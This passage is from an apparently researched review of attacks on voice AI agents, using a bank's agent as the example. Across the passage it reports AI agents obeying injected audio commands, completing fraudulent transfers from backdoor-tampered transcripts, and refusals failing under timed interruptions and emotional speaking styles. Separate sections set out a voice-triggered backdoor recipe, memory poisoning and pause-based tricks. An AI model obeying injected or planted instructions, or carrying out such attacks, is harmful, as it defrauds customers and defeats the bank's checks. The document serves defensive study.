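| Voice separation, transcription and GPT-4o | 97.2% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
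| Step-Audio-2-mini | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini after extra training | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

Among the models without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, but it still gave a substantive answer to 41% of the bystander questions it should have declined. Kimi-Audio understood bystanders best in this group, but declined less than a third of the time when it should have. Llama-Omni 2 looks protective only because it chose "I don't know" so often that it also failed the person it was supposed to serve. Converting the speech to text did not solve the problem, since a cascade that separated the voices before transcribing them still failed on about half of the bystander questions.

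Some of the apparent restraint may reflect a failure to recognize the bystander's words. A model that missed them would also choose "I don't know", and the general-mode results show that this must have happened often. A louder bystander might therefore lose more privacy than these figures suggest.

Removing the description of the main speaker also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on bystander questions in selective mode from 59.2% to 45.6%. A bank's agent has no such description unless the bank's software supplies one, perhaps from the customer's enrolled voice.

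Extra training helped a great deal. Zhan and colleagues trained two open models on about 75,000 questions, each paired with one instruction to answer and another to refuse if the question concerned a bystander. Step-Audio-2-mini then reached 96.1%, 36.9 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's abstract gives this lead as 47 points, but that is the gap to the cascade. When the questions were open-ended instead of multiple choice, the same model declined 96% of those about bystanders, up from 48%.

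But the training always involved one main speaker and one bystander, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the model may fail with more than one main speaker. This could happen when two joint account holders share a speakerphone. SH-Bench also tests only whether a model reveals what a bystander said, not whether it obeys the bystander. A model that lets a bystander's words into its answers seems likely to let them into its tool calls too, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

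### Using the voice as a key

People can also share an agent by speaking to it at different times. For example, a woman tells her family's assistant about a medical appointment, and an hour later her brother asks what she has planned. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech models on such exchanges in English and Chinese. One speaker reveals a secret and asks the model to keep it confidential, and then either the same speaker or another person asks about it.

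The benchmark has three tiers. In the first, the speaker tells the model to share a secret with nobody. In the second, the speaker asks the model to keep the secret between the two of them, so it should reveal the secret only to that speaker. In the third, the speaker doesn't ask for confidentiality, so the model has to infer that the information is private and apply the same rule as in the second. The table gives accuracy in English for five models and for a text model that received the exact words with a correct label for each speaker.

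| Model | Tell nobody | Tell only the owner | Infer that it is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 26.9% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text with speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last two columns, and the open models did no better. In the second tier, for example, Kimi-Audio refused often, regardless of whose voice it heard. It withheld the secret from strangers 73% of the time, but half of all its refusals were to the owner.

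Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the voice, but in the second tier it revealed the secret in 23% of the tests with the wrong person. When the researchers chose a second speaker who sounded like the owner, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 60.9%. An attacker with a clone of the owner's voice would presumably do at least as well as a stranger who sounds similar.

The main test used synthetic speech, so eighteen volunteers recorded 586 of the utterances to check whether that affected the results. The pattern was the same. On the English recordings of the second tier, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.9%, and the three open models scored between 48.9% and 53.6%. When the first speaker stated something harmless and the second asked about it, these models answered correctly about 90% to 99% of the time in English, so the failures weren't due to a general inability to follow two speakers.

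The comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues suggests that voice processing is a major barrier, although they argue that the ultimate barrier is common-sense reasoning instead, because performance drops when models have to infer what is private. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 22 points more accurate in the second tier, and 30 points in the third, when it read labelled text instead of listening to audio. With the text, moving from an explicit request to an inferred one lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. Some of the gap between audio and text may come from misheard words, but knowing for certain who spoke probably accounts for much of it.

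The researchers also trained Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of such dialogues, mixed with general speech tasks to preserve its other abilities. Its English accuracy in the second tier rose from 49.6% to 83.9%, but fell to 77.5% when the voices were similar. That is much better than chance but would be a poor basis for deciding who may hear an account balance.

### A spoken question against a typed one

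An agent may also have to choose between the user's instruction and one that someone else has inserted into a recording. Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with five models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. The user typed a question about a spoken summary of a research paper. The researchers added a different spoken question to the recording and counted the defence as successful if the model answered the user's question. They repeated the test with an added instruction telling the model to prioritise the user's request.

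| Model | Answered the user, no protection | With protective instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 32% |
| SALMONN-7B | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 98% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 96% |

GPT-4o-audio-preview followed the added question almost every time, and telling it not to made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues found no relation between robustness and whether a model was open or closed, and the two most robust models include one of each. They also found that models which follow instructions well tended to be worse at resisting injected audio. With only five models this is weak evidence, but it matches the result in *Piggybacking on Perception*, where the more capable listener also obeyed hidden commands more often.

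The models ranked differently depending on the kind of attack. One test added speech that expressed a gender stereotype before asking the model about a speaker's abilities. GPT-4o-audio-preview was almost unaffected, although it did worst when the recording contained a competing question. In another test, adding ordinary sounds such as running water misled the models about a conversation's location in 36% to 90% of attempts. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that resists one type of injection will resist the others.

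The researchers inserted synthetic clips into audio files rather than interrupting live calls. The added questions were also harmless, and a model might have answered them simply to be helpful. It might be more likely to refuse a request to move money. Still, the user's instruction arrived as text and the intruding one as sound, which should make them easy to tell apart, whereas both arrive as sound on a telephone call.

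### One person's voice as the trigger

In all of these failures, the model has too little information about who is speaking. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London described a backdoor that relies instead on the model having learned to recognise one person's voice. The attacker plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

Speech recognisers learn to write the same words whoever says them, so the researchers trained the model in two phases. In the first, a speech recogniser continued to learn transcription while also learning to name which of 251 speakers it was hearing:

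L = L_transcription + 0.3 × L_speaker

Each L is an error that training tries to reduce. The researchers then discarded the part that named speakers, but the model's internal representation of speech still separated speakers more clearly. In the second phase, they paired the target's recordings with text the attacker chose, and other people's recordings with correct transcripts. They used two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech, then tested the result on real recordings from different sessions.

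In the simplest attack, the model replaced whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often this happened for each target with the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, averaged over three training runs.

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% |

With Dench as the target, the attack's success rate on NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet was 97.0%. Whisper-medium produced the phrase for 1.7% of other people's clips, and Parakeet for none. Similar voices set off the backdoor more often. In Whisper-medium, 10.9% of clips from the speakers closest to Watts did so. Restricting Dench's speech to the telephone band lowered the success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, and results varied very widely between training runs, so an attacker could not count on the backdoor working over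 an ordinary phone line.

A subtler version of the attack tried to add or remove a "not" while leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, and it worked on 35.0% of suitable clips. One such change would reverse the meaning of a customer's instruction "don't close the account".

#### The $5,000 transfers

In the test most directly relevant to a bank, the tampered model added a request to transfer $5,000 after Dench's words in the transcript. Whisper-medium did this in 93.2% of her clips, and the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B in 77.4%. The researchers then gave a sample of the transcripts containing the added request to four text-based agents in a simulated bank and checked whether the transfer went through.

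| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

These rates exclude transcripts in which the speech model failed to insert the request. For Whisper-medium and Opus, the combined rate would be about 77% of what Dench said (0.932 × 0.823). The agents had little reason to object, because the transcript was their user's message and contained a transfer request.

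The transfer test attacked a cascade in which Qwen2.5-Omni only produced a transcript for another model, although it can process sound directly. The study did not include a speech-to-speech agent that makes its own tool calls. A text filter in this cascade could detect the request for $5,000 but not that the customer never made it. Speaker verification would not have helped either, because it would have correctly confirmed that the customer was on the line.

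#### Removing the backdoor

Retraining the tampered Whisper-medium on untampered speech almost eliminated the backdoor. For Patel and Watts, the attack's success rate fell from 55.4% and 66.4% to no more than 2.3%, even when the new recordings did not include the target. An organisation that retrains such a recogniser on its own calls might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

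Qwen2.5-Omni 3B kept more of the backdoor. Retraining on one general speech collection lowered the backdoor's average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. After retraining on a different collection that excluded the target speakers, Patel's backdoor almost disappeared, while Watts's still worked 30.2% of the time. Adding Watts's recordings reduced her backdoor's success rate to zero, but a defender who doesn't know the target wouldn't know whose recordings to add. With data from only two people, the researchers could not explain why the results differed.

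Disguising the caller's voice before the model received it lowered attack success rates on Whisper-medium to 7.3% or less. The rates rose back to between 52.6% and 99.1% when the attacker's training data included disguised samples.

The tampering raised Whisper-medium's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2% on one standard test that the model had not trained on. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* advises organisations to compare a fine-tuned model with the original before trusting it. That comparison could reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it would expose the trigger only if the test included the target's voice.

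### Should the model receive the voice at all?

Transcription does not require knowing who is speaking. Even so, a simple classifier could identify the target from the internal representations of the tampered Whisper models with about 98% accuracy, including those that had skipped the speaker-naming phase. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Model Hears You* that developers and deployers should apply the computer security principle of least privilege to information about the speaker, giving each component only the access it needs for its task. An agent that reports the status of a parcel needs the order number, but probably not the caller's accent, mood or apparent age.

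He and colleagues found that models that process speech directly created more risks than cascades of inferring identity, detecting emotion and making biased decisions. They also ask whether the direct models store voiceprints, which could trigger laws on biometric data. They want evaluations to cover how much information a model should have access to, as well as how it behaves.

Results from *AudioTrust* support limiting access rather than just telling a model to be discreet. When asked to infer private attributes such as age or ethnicity from a recording, the 14 models tested refused 9% of the time on average. Instructions to protect privacy raised this only to 12%. When asked to repeat private details that someone had spoken aloud, the models refused 30% of the time without such instructions and 64% with them. The models seem more likely to treat a spoken account number as private than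 facts they can infer from a voice.

Withholding the voice removes cues that enable profiling but also help an agent understand a call. Transcription can lose intonation and signs that several people are speaking, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so the agent may again mistake a question for an order or the brother's consent for the customer's.

A compromise is to give the language model a transcript with speaker labels instead of the audio. The labelled-text results in *VoxPrivacy* suggest that this could work better than letting the model judge voices itself, but those labels were always correct. In a real call, another component would have to label the speakers from the audio, and it would sometimes accept impostors or reject real customers. Because it would still process the caller's voice, it would raise the same questions about voiceprints. If an attacker had tampered with the speech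 recogniser, the language model would receive a corrupted transcript labelled with the right customer's name.

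## How can timing, tone and persistence steer the conversation?

A voice agent can recognise every word and know who is calling, but still misjudge the state of the conversation. It has to decide whether the caller has finished speaking, whether to stop when interrupted, whether a murmur counts as agreement, and which earlier statements to rely on. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex models, defines eight such actions, including taking a turn, holding the floor and stopping. A caller can influence these decisions with ordinary speech, without computing a perturbation or cloning a voice.

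Researchers have shown that a caller's timing and tone can change what a model says, but they have hardly tested whether these can also make an agent move money.

### When has the caller finished?

People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, but the meaning of a silence depends on what the speaker intends. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, collected 9,728 episodes, most from recorded conversations, and had people label the speaker's intention in each. The annotators judged silence acceptable 5% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, and 90% of the time when the speaker had paused but meant to continue. The best of eleven systems scored 0.47 for timing, compared with 0.86 for humans. The systems tended to answer quickly whatever the speaker intended.

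In 38% of the episodes, the dialogue alone left the speaker's intention ambiguous. Knowing how that person usually talks resolved more than half of these cases, but a bank's agent doesn't know how a first-time caller usually talks.

Many models seem to react mainly to silence. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic speaker who delivered monologues with almost no pauses. PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's extension of Moshi, began speaking after 10% of neutral sentences. A 1.5-second silence raised this to 83%. It also raised the rate from 0% to 98% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, another open model, and from 0% to 20% for VoiceChat. When the speaker announced that she was done but kept talking, PersonaPlex began speaking only 17% of the time.

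Training data can strengthen this habit. According to *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026), adding Fisher, a collection of recorded phone calls, made a model respond faster but handle pauses worse. Instructions don't reliably prevent it. In an example from *Instruct-FD* (2026), Moshi had been told to stay silent when the user paused while thinking aloud, but it answered after 0.16 seconds.

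Measured rates of voice agents mistakenly taking the turn during a pause depend heavily on the set-up. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* that Moshi took the turn in 45% of synthetic pauses. A table in *SteerablePlex* (2026) lists 99% for Moshi and 26% for an older version of Google's Gemini Live.

A dishonest caller could exploit this eagerness by pausing mid-sentence. She might say "the other account holder has confirmed", wait for the agent to start the transfer, and then add "that she'll call you tomorrow". The recording would contain a true sentence, but the agent would have acted on only the first half. This attack is plausible against an agent that commits to an action as soon as it takes the turn, but none of these experiments connected a model to an account.

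### Interrupting the agent

Developers want an agent to stop when a caller interrupts, so an attacker who interrupts is using a normal feature. In tests by Ohashi and colleagues, Moshi and PersonaPlex responded to 92% and 94% of interruptions. When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as a simulated caller, faint noises and short murmurs from the other side made it stop mid-sentence, so they had to block incoming sound while it spoke. A similar noise near a customer's phone might cut off an agent before it reads out a warning, though the researchers didn't test this.

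The most direct evidence of an interruption attack comes from *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, September 2026), which tested four open full-duplex models on 720 harmful requests, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from HarmBench. A synthetic voice made each request in a neutral tone, then added a fixed phrase designed to draw the model into answering, either half a second or a full second after the request ended. For comparison, the researchers also played the phrase immediately after the request, after the model had finished replying, or not at all. A classifier judged a transcript of the whole response.

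The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful with the phrase that worked best in preliminary tests. PersonaPlex-RL is a version of PersonaPlex with extra training in turn-taking.

| Model and requests | No phrase | Right after request | 0.5 s later | 1 s later | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4 | 39.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
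| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2 | 34.2 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 40.3 |
| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 25.7 |

Interrupting PersonaPlex raised its rate on AdvBench from 6.5% to 40.3%, but most of that increase did not require an interruption. Saying the same words after the reply raised the rate to 31.2%, so interrupting added 9.1 of the 33.8 points. On HarmBench, interrupting PersonaPlex after half a second was only 2 points better than waiting for the reply to end, well within the variation between runs. With PersonaPlex-RL, waiting worked slightly better than either delayed interruption.

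The preliminary tests also suggest that the words matter more than the act of interrupting. When the researchers interrupted PersonaPlex's refusals with a simple plea for help, the share of its responses that were harmful fell from 6.2% to zero, while the most effective phrase raised it to 37.9%. The researchers chose their phrases using PersonaPlex and AdvBench, so the HarmBench results better indicate how well the attack works on new requests.

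The other two models do not show a general weakness to interruption. A different phrase raised FLM-Audio's rate of harmful responses by 10.3 points on AdvBench and 13.7 on HarmBench when it came half a second after the request. But recordings without the added phrase suggest that FLM-Audio would have started speaking by then in only 5.4% of trials, so the phrase usually came before the reply. BayLing-Duplex gave fewer harmful responses when interrupted, with the rate on AdvBench falling from 41.2% to 15.3%. Roh, Chandran and colleagues warn that the interruption may simply have cut its answers short.

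Ordinary interruptions appear to have little effect on refusals. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) reports that full-duplex models refused at least 90% of harmful requests over several rounds of conversation, and that interruptions made no significant difference. This is compatible with *DuplexJail* because its interruptions contained words chosen to get around a refusal. An attacker also doesn't need to see the model's internal text to time these interruptions. On AdvBench, interrupting PersonaPlex when a refusal appeared in that text succeeded 35.6% of the time, less often than interrupting after a fixed one-second delay.

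### Does training for smoother turn-taking weaken refusals?

Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded staying silent during a pause, answering soon after a turn ended, murmuring at the right moments, and responding promptly to an interruption. A language model also rated some replies for relevance and naturalness, but no part of the score specifically rewarded a justified refusal.

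The researchers trained one version of each model on Fisher and another on Seamless, which includes both natural conversations and scenes improvised by actors. GPT-Realtime then pressed the models with hazardous requests over several turns. A second language model scored how smoothly each model took turns and how well it recognised the hazard and kept to its limits, with higher scores being better.

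| Model | Turn-taking | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Moshi trained on Fisher | 3.86 | 2.82 |
| Moshi trained on Seamless | 4.16 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.84 | 3.26 |
| PersonaPlex trained on Fisher | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| PersonaPlex trained on Seamless | 4.51 | 3.28 |

Only PersonaPlex trained on Fisher became less safe, and its turn-taking in this test also got worse. The Seamless version took turns much more smoothly with almost no change in safety. The researchers think the casual, cooperative style of Fisher's callers overrode some of PersonaPlex's caution. In an example they give, the original model failed to refuse a harmful request, and the Fisher version gave short responses such as "Yeah". Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* (2026), the documentation for one of the trained models, also warns that conversational style can affect safety.

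*DuplexJail* reports less reassuring results for Seamless. Without any added phrase, PersonaPlex-RL, the Seamless version, gave harmful responses to 9.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 6.5% for the original. On HarmBench the figures were 14.7% and 11.0%. These gaps are small, but they suggest some weakening that the safety score did not capture. Training for smoother conversation does not have to make a model less safe, but a deploying organisation would need to test refusals again afterwards.

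### What counts as agreement?

Suppose a bank's voice agent is reading back a transfer when the customer says "mm-hm" to show that she is following. If the agent treats this as consent, it may send the money before she has heard the account number. An attacker could try to cause this by chatting to her during the call, so that the agent hears her say "yeah" to him during the readback. No experiment described here measured how often an agent would treat such a response as consent.

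A caller can also claim that someone has already agreed, like the account holder who talks over the agent and says that the other holder has confirmed. The closest evidence is a test in which Peng and colleagues gave Moshi and PersonaPlex ten seconds of silence to respond to a false claim attributed to an authority. Only 14% of Moshi's replies and 15% of PersonaPlex's challenged or doubted the claim. Most of the others continued the topic, often going along with what the speaker had said. In a related test, asking the models in advance to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong barely changed how often they spoke up.

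These tests involved no attacker, and the claims were general facts rather than statements about an account. PersonaPlex's only instruction was that it enjoyed a good conversation, whereas a bank could tell its agent to check every claimed confirmation against its records. Given these results, relying on the model alone to reject false claims is risky without such a check.

The agent's brief acknowledgements can also cause confusion. Full-Duplex-Bench, the test suite that Ohashi and colleagues used, treats a very short, one-word utterance as a backchannel, a sign that the listener is following. If a caller asks "so you've waived the fee?" and the agent says "yeah", the benchmark could count the reply as good listening, even though the caller has reason to think the bank agreed.

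### Tone and speaking style

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speaker's emotion weakens a model's refusals. They synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, keeping the words and the speaker the same, and played the resulting 8,320 recordings to ten models.

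The effects of emotion varied widely between models. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of neutral requests and 16.9% of very angry ones, a difference of about 70 requests out of 520. Anger had the opposite effect on SALMONN 7B, whose rate fell from 34.2% to 22.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4% with every emotion. Refusals seem to fail unpredictably when a voice changes. It seems less likely that anger works by putting pressure on the model, because that ought to push different models in roughly the same direction.

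Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion often poses the greatest risk, but their evidence is thin. Medium intensity produced the highest rate in only five of the ten models, and some of the differences were tiny. For one model, low and medium intensity differed by a single request.

In ordinary speech, emotion changes the words as well as the voice. Li, Zhou and colleagues separated the two in *StyleBreak* (2026). They had GPT-4 rewrite harmful requests in emotional language, then synthesised them in voices that varied in emotion, age and gender. They also trained a small network to choose the most promising style for each request. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered within three attempts.

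| Model | Plain spoken request | Emotional wording | Emotional wording and varied voice | With chosen style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| MERaLiON | 4.0 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| Ultravox | 4.0 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

Wording accounted for more of the first two increases in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, while Ultravox reacted mainly to the voice. An attacker who can try different styles can therefore raise success rates on all four models, but has to learn what works on each. Styles chosen using Qwen2-Audio also raised success rates against GPT-4o by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points.

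When the researchers varied one characteristic at a time, elderly voices got more harmful answers than children's voices, and male voices got more than female ones. A voice's age isn't a form of pressure, so this effect fits better under signal-level manipulation, even though the method resembles acting.

Both studies measured harmful answers to plainly harmful requests, which are different from a tearful customer asking a bank to skip a security question. The *AudioTrust* tests of impostors who used emotional pressure are closer to that situation, but the model only accepted or rejected the caller and did not operate an account.

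### Persistence

One possible advantage of persistence is that a caller can divide a request into steps. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reviews research on attacks against text models in which each message looks fairly harmless but the whole conversation does not. Safety training is also sensitive to the length and structure of the conversation before the final request. A caller might similarly ask an agent for small exceptions one at a time, when it would have refused them all together. But some multi-turn attacks also work when the attacker compresses them into a single message, so repetition isn't always what makes them succeed.

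*MTR-DuplexBench* found no decline in refusals over successive rounds of speech. But it chose the requests for each round at random, so it mostly measured whether a model refuses less often as a conversation goes on, not whether a caller can gradually lead it to accept a request it would otherwise refuse.

The second advantage is that the agent may get worse during a long call. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) used GPT-Live-1 as a simulated user that could interrupt and murmur. Over time, PersonaPlex became less responsive and the quality of what it said declined. The researchers' remedy helped PersonaPlex for 20 minutes, but when they used the remedy's default settings on MiniCPM-o 4.5, 96.7% of sessions ended by the tenth minute.

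This study had no attacker either. An agent might lose track of a required check after a caller stalls for a quarter of an hour, but the study measured a decline in conversation, and refusals could hold up better or worse. The multi-turn calls in *Aegis* are closer to what a persistent fraudster would do.

### What does the agent carry forward?

An agent has to remember corrections. If the customer says "no, 300", the new amount should replace the old one, and Full-Duplex-Bench scores models on whether they make such updates. The same ability helps a caller who plants a false statement early in the call, such as that a colleague has already checked her identity. The agent may later treat it as fact, especially if it no longer distinguishes what the bank's software reported from what the caller said.

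Some agents also keep information between calls. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for text agents. The system puts each question and answer into a queue of recent exchanges, then moves older exchanges into groups by topic as new ones arrive. When a later question is on the same topic, the system adds the stored material to the model's input. An attacker may therefore only need to say something that the agent will save and a later question will retrieve, without breaking into the memory store.

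*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems rewrote hedged remarks as settled facts when saving them, and the agent then followed them. In the bank example, the brother's remark "I think my sister said I could approve payments" might be saved as "brother may approve payments", which omits both his doubt and the fact that he was the source.

A false memory can override an answer the model could work out itself. In an arithmetic example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), stored material led an agent to associate Tuesdays with doubling. It recognised that the correct answer was 61 but still gave 122. How often false memories change answers depends on the model. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), they changed 82 of 1,064 multiple-choice answers, or just under 8%. The rate reached 34% on cybersecurity questions for the small open model Phi3-14b,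 while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none of its answers on that subject.

These experiments used text agents, so they show how planted memories can work but not how often they would succeed by telephone. With speech, the system might also save a misrecognised word or attribute a bystander's remark to the customer. For each memory used in important decisions, Xu and colleagues recommend recording whose information it is, where it came from, when it applied and how it has changed. They also point out that recognising a returning caller's voice does not authorise the system to act on everything stored under that person's name.

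### Harmful speech and wrong actions

The results on interruption, turn-taking training and emotional delivery all concern what a model says, so they don't establish that the same methods would make an agent take a wrong action. Explaining something dangerous breaks a general rule the model learned in training, while skipping a text-message confirmation breaks a rule specific to the bank, and the model may follow one kind of rule better than the other. The attacker also needs the agent to choose the right tool and fill in a usable payee and amount, and the bank's software can still refuse the request.

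More tool calls would not by themselves show that an attack works. *Duopra* (2026), which describes a full-duplex model trained to use tools, reports that an intermediate version of the model made calls more often than its predecessor but completed hardly any more tasks.

A voice agent that rarely says anything harmful can still take unsafe actions, such as misrouting a transfer while giving a harmless reply. Some memory tests also score speech and action together. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) gives its highest scores if an agent states, uses or acts on a planted falsehood, so a high score may mean only that the agent repeated it.

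*DuplexJail* keeps the caller's words fixed and changes only when they arrive, so its design would suit a test of how timing affects an agent's actions. Researchers could connect the models to a simulated bank, play the same words before, during and after the agent explains a required check, and count how many transfers go through without the check.

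## How does a manipulated call become a wrong action?

After a caller misleads a bank's voice agent, the attack can still fail at any step before the transfer is completed. Ordinary calls go through the same steps and sometimes go wrong too, so a wrong transfer does not prove that anyone attacked the bank.

### From sound to a changed record

Before a transfer goes through, the agent has to recognise the customer's words, attribute them to a speaker, work out what she wants, choose a tool and fill in its arguments, such as the amount and the two accounts. The model or the bank's software must then authorise the transfer.

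Mistakes in earlier stages carry over into later ones. If the agent hears "fifteen" as "fifty", it can choose the right tool and still fill in 50. An authorisation check will pass, because the customer is allowed to move 50 dollars. If the agent attributes her brother's remark to her, the check will pass for the same reason. Wang and colleagues argue that protection designed for one stage doesn't necessarily secure the whole system, and that gaps can open between stages.

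Some mistakes don't lead to a wrong action. If the agent mishears an account number and no such account exists, the software rejects the transfer, and the customer loses only time.

### An invented attack, stage by stage

Suppose each of the 1,000 impostors who call the invented bank with cloned voices asks for a payment to a new payee. The voice check still accepts 30% of them, and the other figures below are also invented. Each figure is the chance that a call that reaches a stage will pass it, so multiplying them gives the chance of a completed transfer. The last column shows the same stages for genuine customers who want to pay someone new.

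| Stage | Impostor | Genuine customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the caller as the customer | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Agent understands the request | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent chooses the transfer tool | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent fills in the right payee and amount | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bank's software authorises the transfer | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Transfer goes through | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All stages | 0.004 | 0.67 |

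About 4 impostors in 1,000 succeed. If the bank removes the authorisation check, the number rises to 214:

0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.214

The check stops 98% of the transfers that impostors would otherwise complete, and 5% of genuine transfers. It stops so many impostors because it requires something most of them lack, such as a confirmation from the customer's own phone. If the voice check were instead made twice as strict, so that 15% of clones passed, 107 impostors would still succeed.

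The agent's own errors also stop some attacks, but they are a poor defence because they stop customers at the same rate. If a better model filled in the arguments correctly 95% of the time, more customers would get what they asked for, but without the authorisation check, successful impostor attacks would also rise from 214 to 255.

If the bank instead left authorisation to the language model, and 90% of the impostors who reached that stage persuaded it, 193 would succeed. One successful lie can get a caller past several stages, even though the table lists them separately.

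When the agent mishears a genuine customer, the most important check is reading the amount back before acting. Authorisation will catch few of these errors, since the customer is entitled to move both the amount they asked for and the amount the agent heard. Suppose the agent gets the amount wrong in 20 of 1,000 calls. If three-quarters of those customers notice the mistake when it is read back, 5 wrong transfers remain.

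### How often do agents get ordinary requests wrong?

The most direct evidence comes from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tested voice agents on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. An agent succeeded only if it left the company's database in the correct final state and gave the caller any required information.

Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% of their tasks when the caller had an American accent, was in a quiet room and didn't tend to interrupt. With varied accents, background noise, lost audio and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. Both sets of calls used the telephone codec G.711. The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks.

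The researchers then added one difficulty at a time to the shop calls. Accents lowered completion by 10 percentage points on average, natural turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. Accents lowered completion by 18 points for xAI's agent but only 1 point for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the effect may be larger or smaller for real speakers.

An agent fails a task in this benchmark if it changes the wrong order, but also if it changes nothing. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models or voice agents could do under easier conditions. They found that the agent made the first critical error in 77 of them and the simulated caller in the other 14. The main obstacle was authentication. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then could not proceed. The failure rate is therefore only an upper limit on the rate of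 wrong actions, which may be much lower.

The tests also measured whether agents wrongly treated sounds and remarks as addressed to them. On average, OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of the murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people that it should have ignored. In one call with Google's agent, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent stopped its readback to tell her to take her time. That was harmless, but an agent that responds to such remarks could also use them in a tool call.

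#### Rapid improvement since then

*𝜏-voice*, an undated post by Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of that rise came from an xAI model with explicit reasoning. By the end of October 2026, Sierra's leaderboard showed GPT-Live-1 completing 84.7% of the English tasks, about as many as GPT-5 had completed in text.

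These scores depend partly on who runs the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the same xAI model at 52.1%, not 67%, according to a secondary report, besthub.dev's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Sierra also sells voice agents, but it has published the code and the recorded conversations so that others can check its results.

Even at 84.7%, an agent fails to complete roughly one task in seven. *DuplexWorld* (2026) uses a stricter measure, Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If every task had an 84.7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the agent would succeed in all four of four attempts only 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The real figure is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on the hardest tasks.

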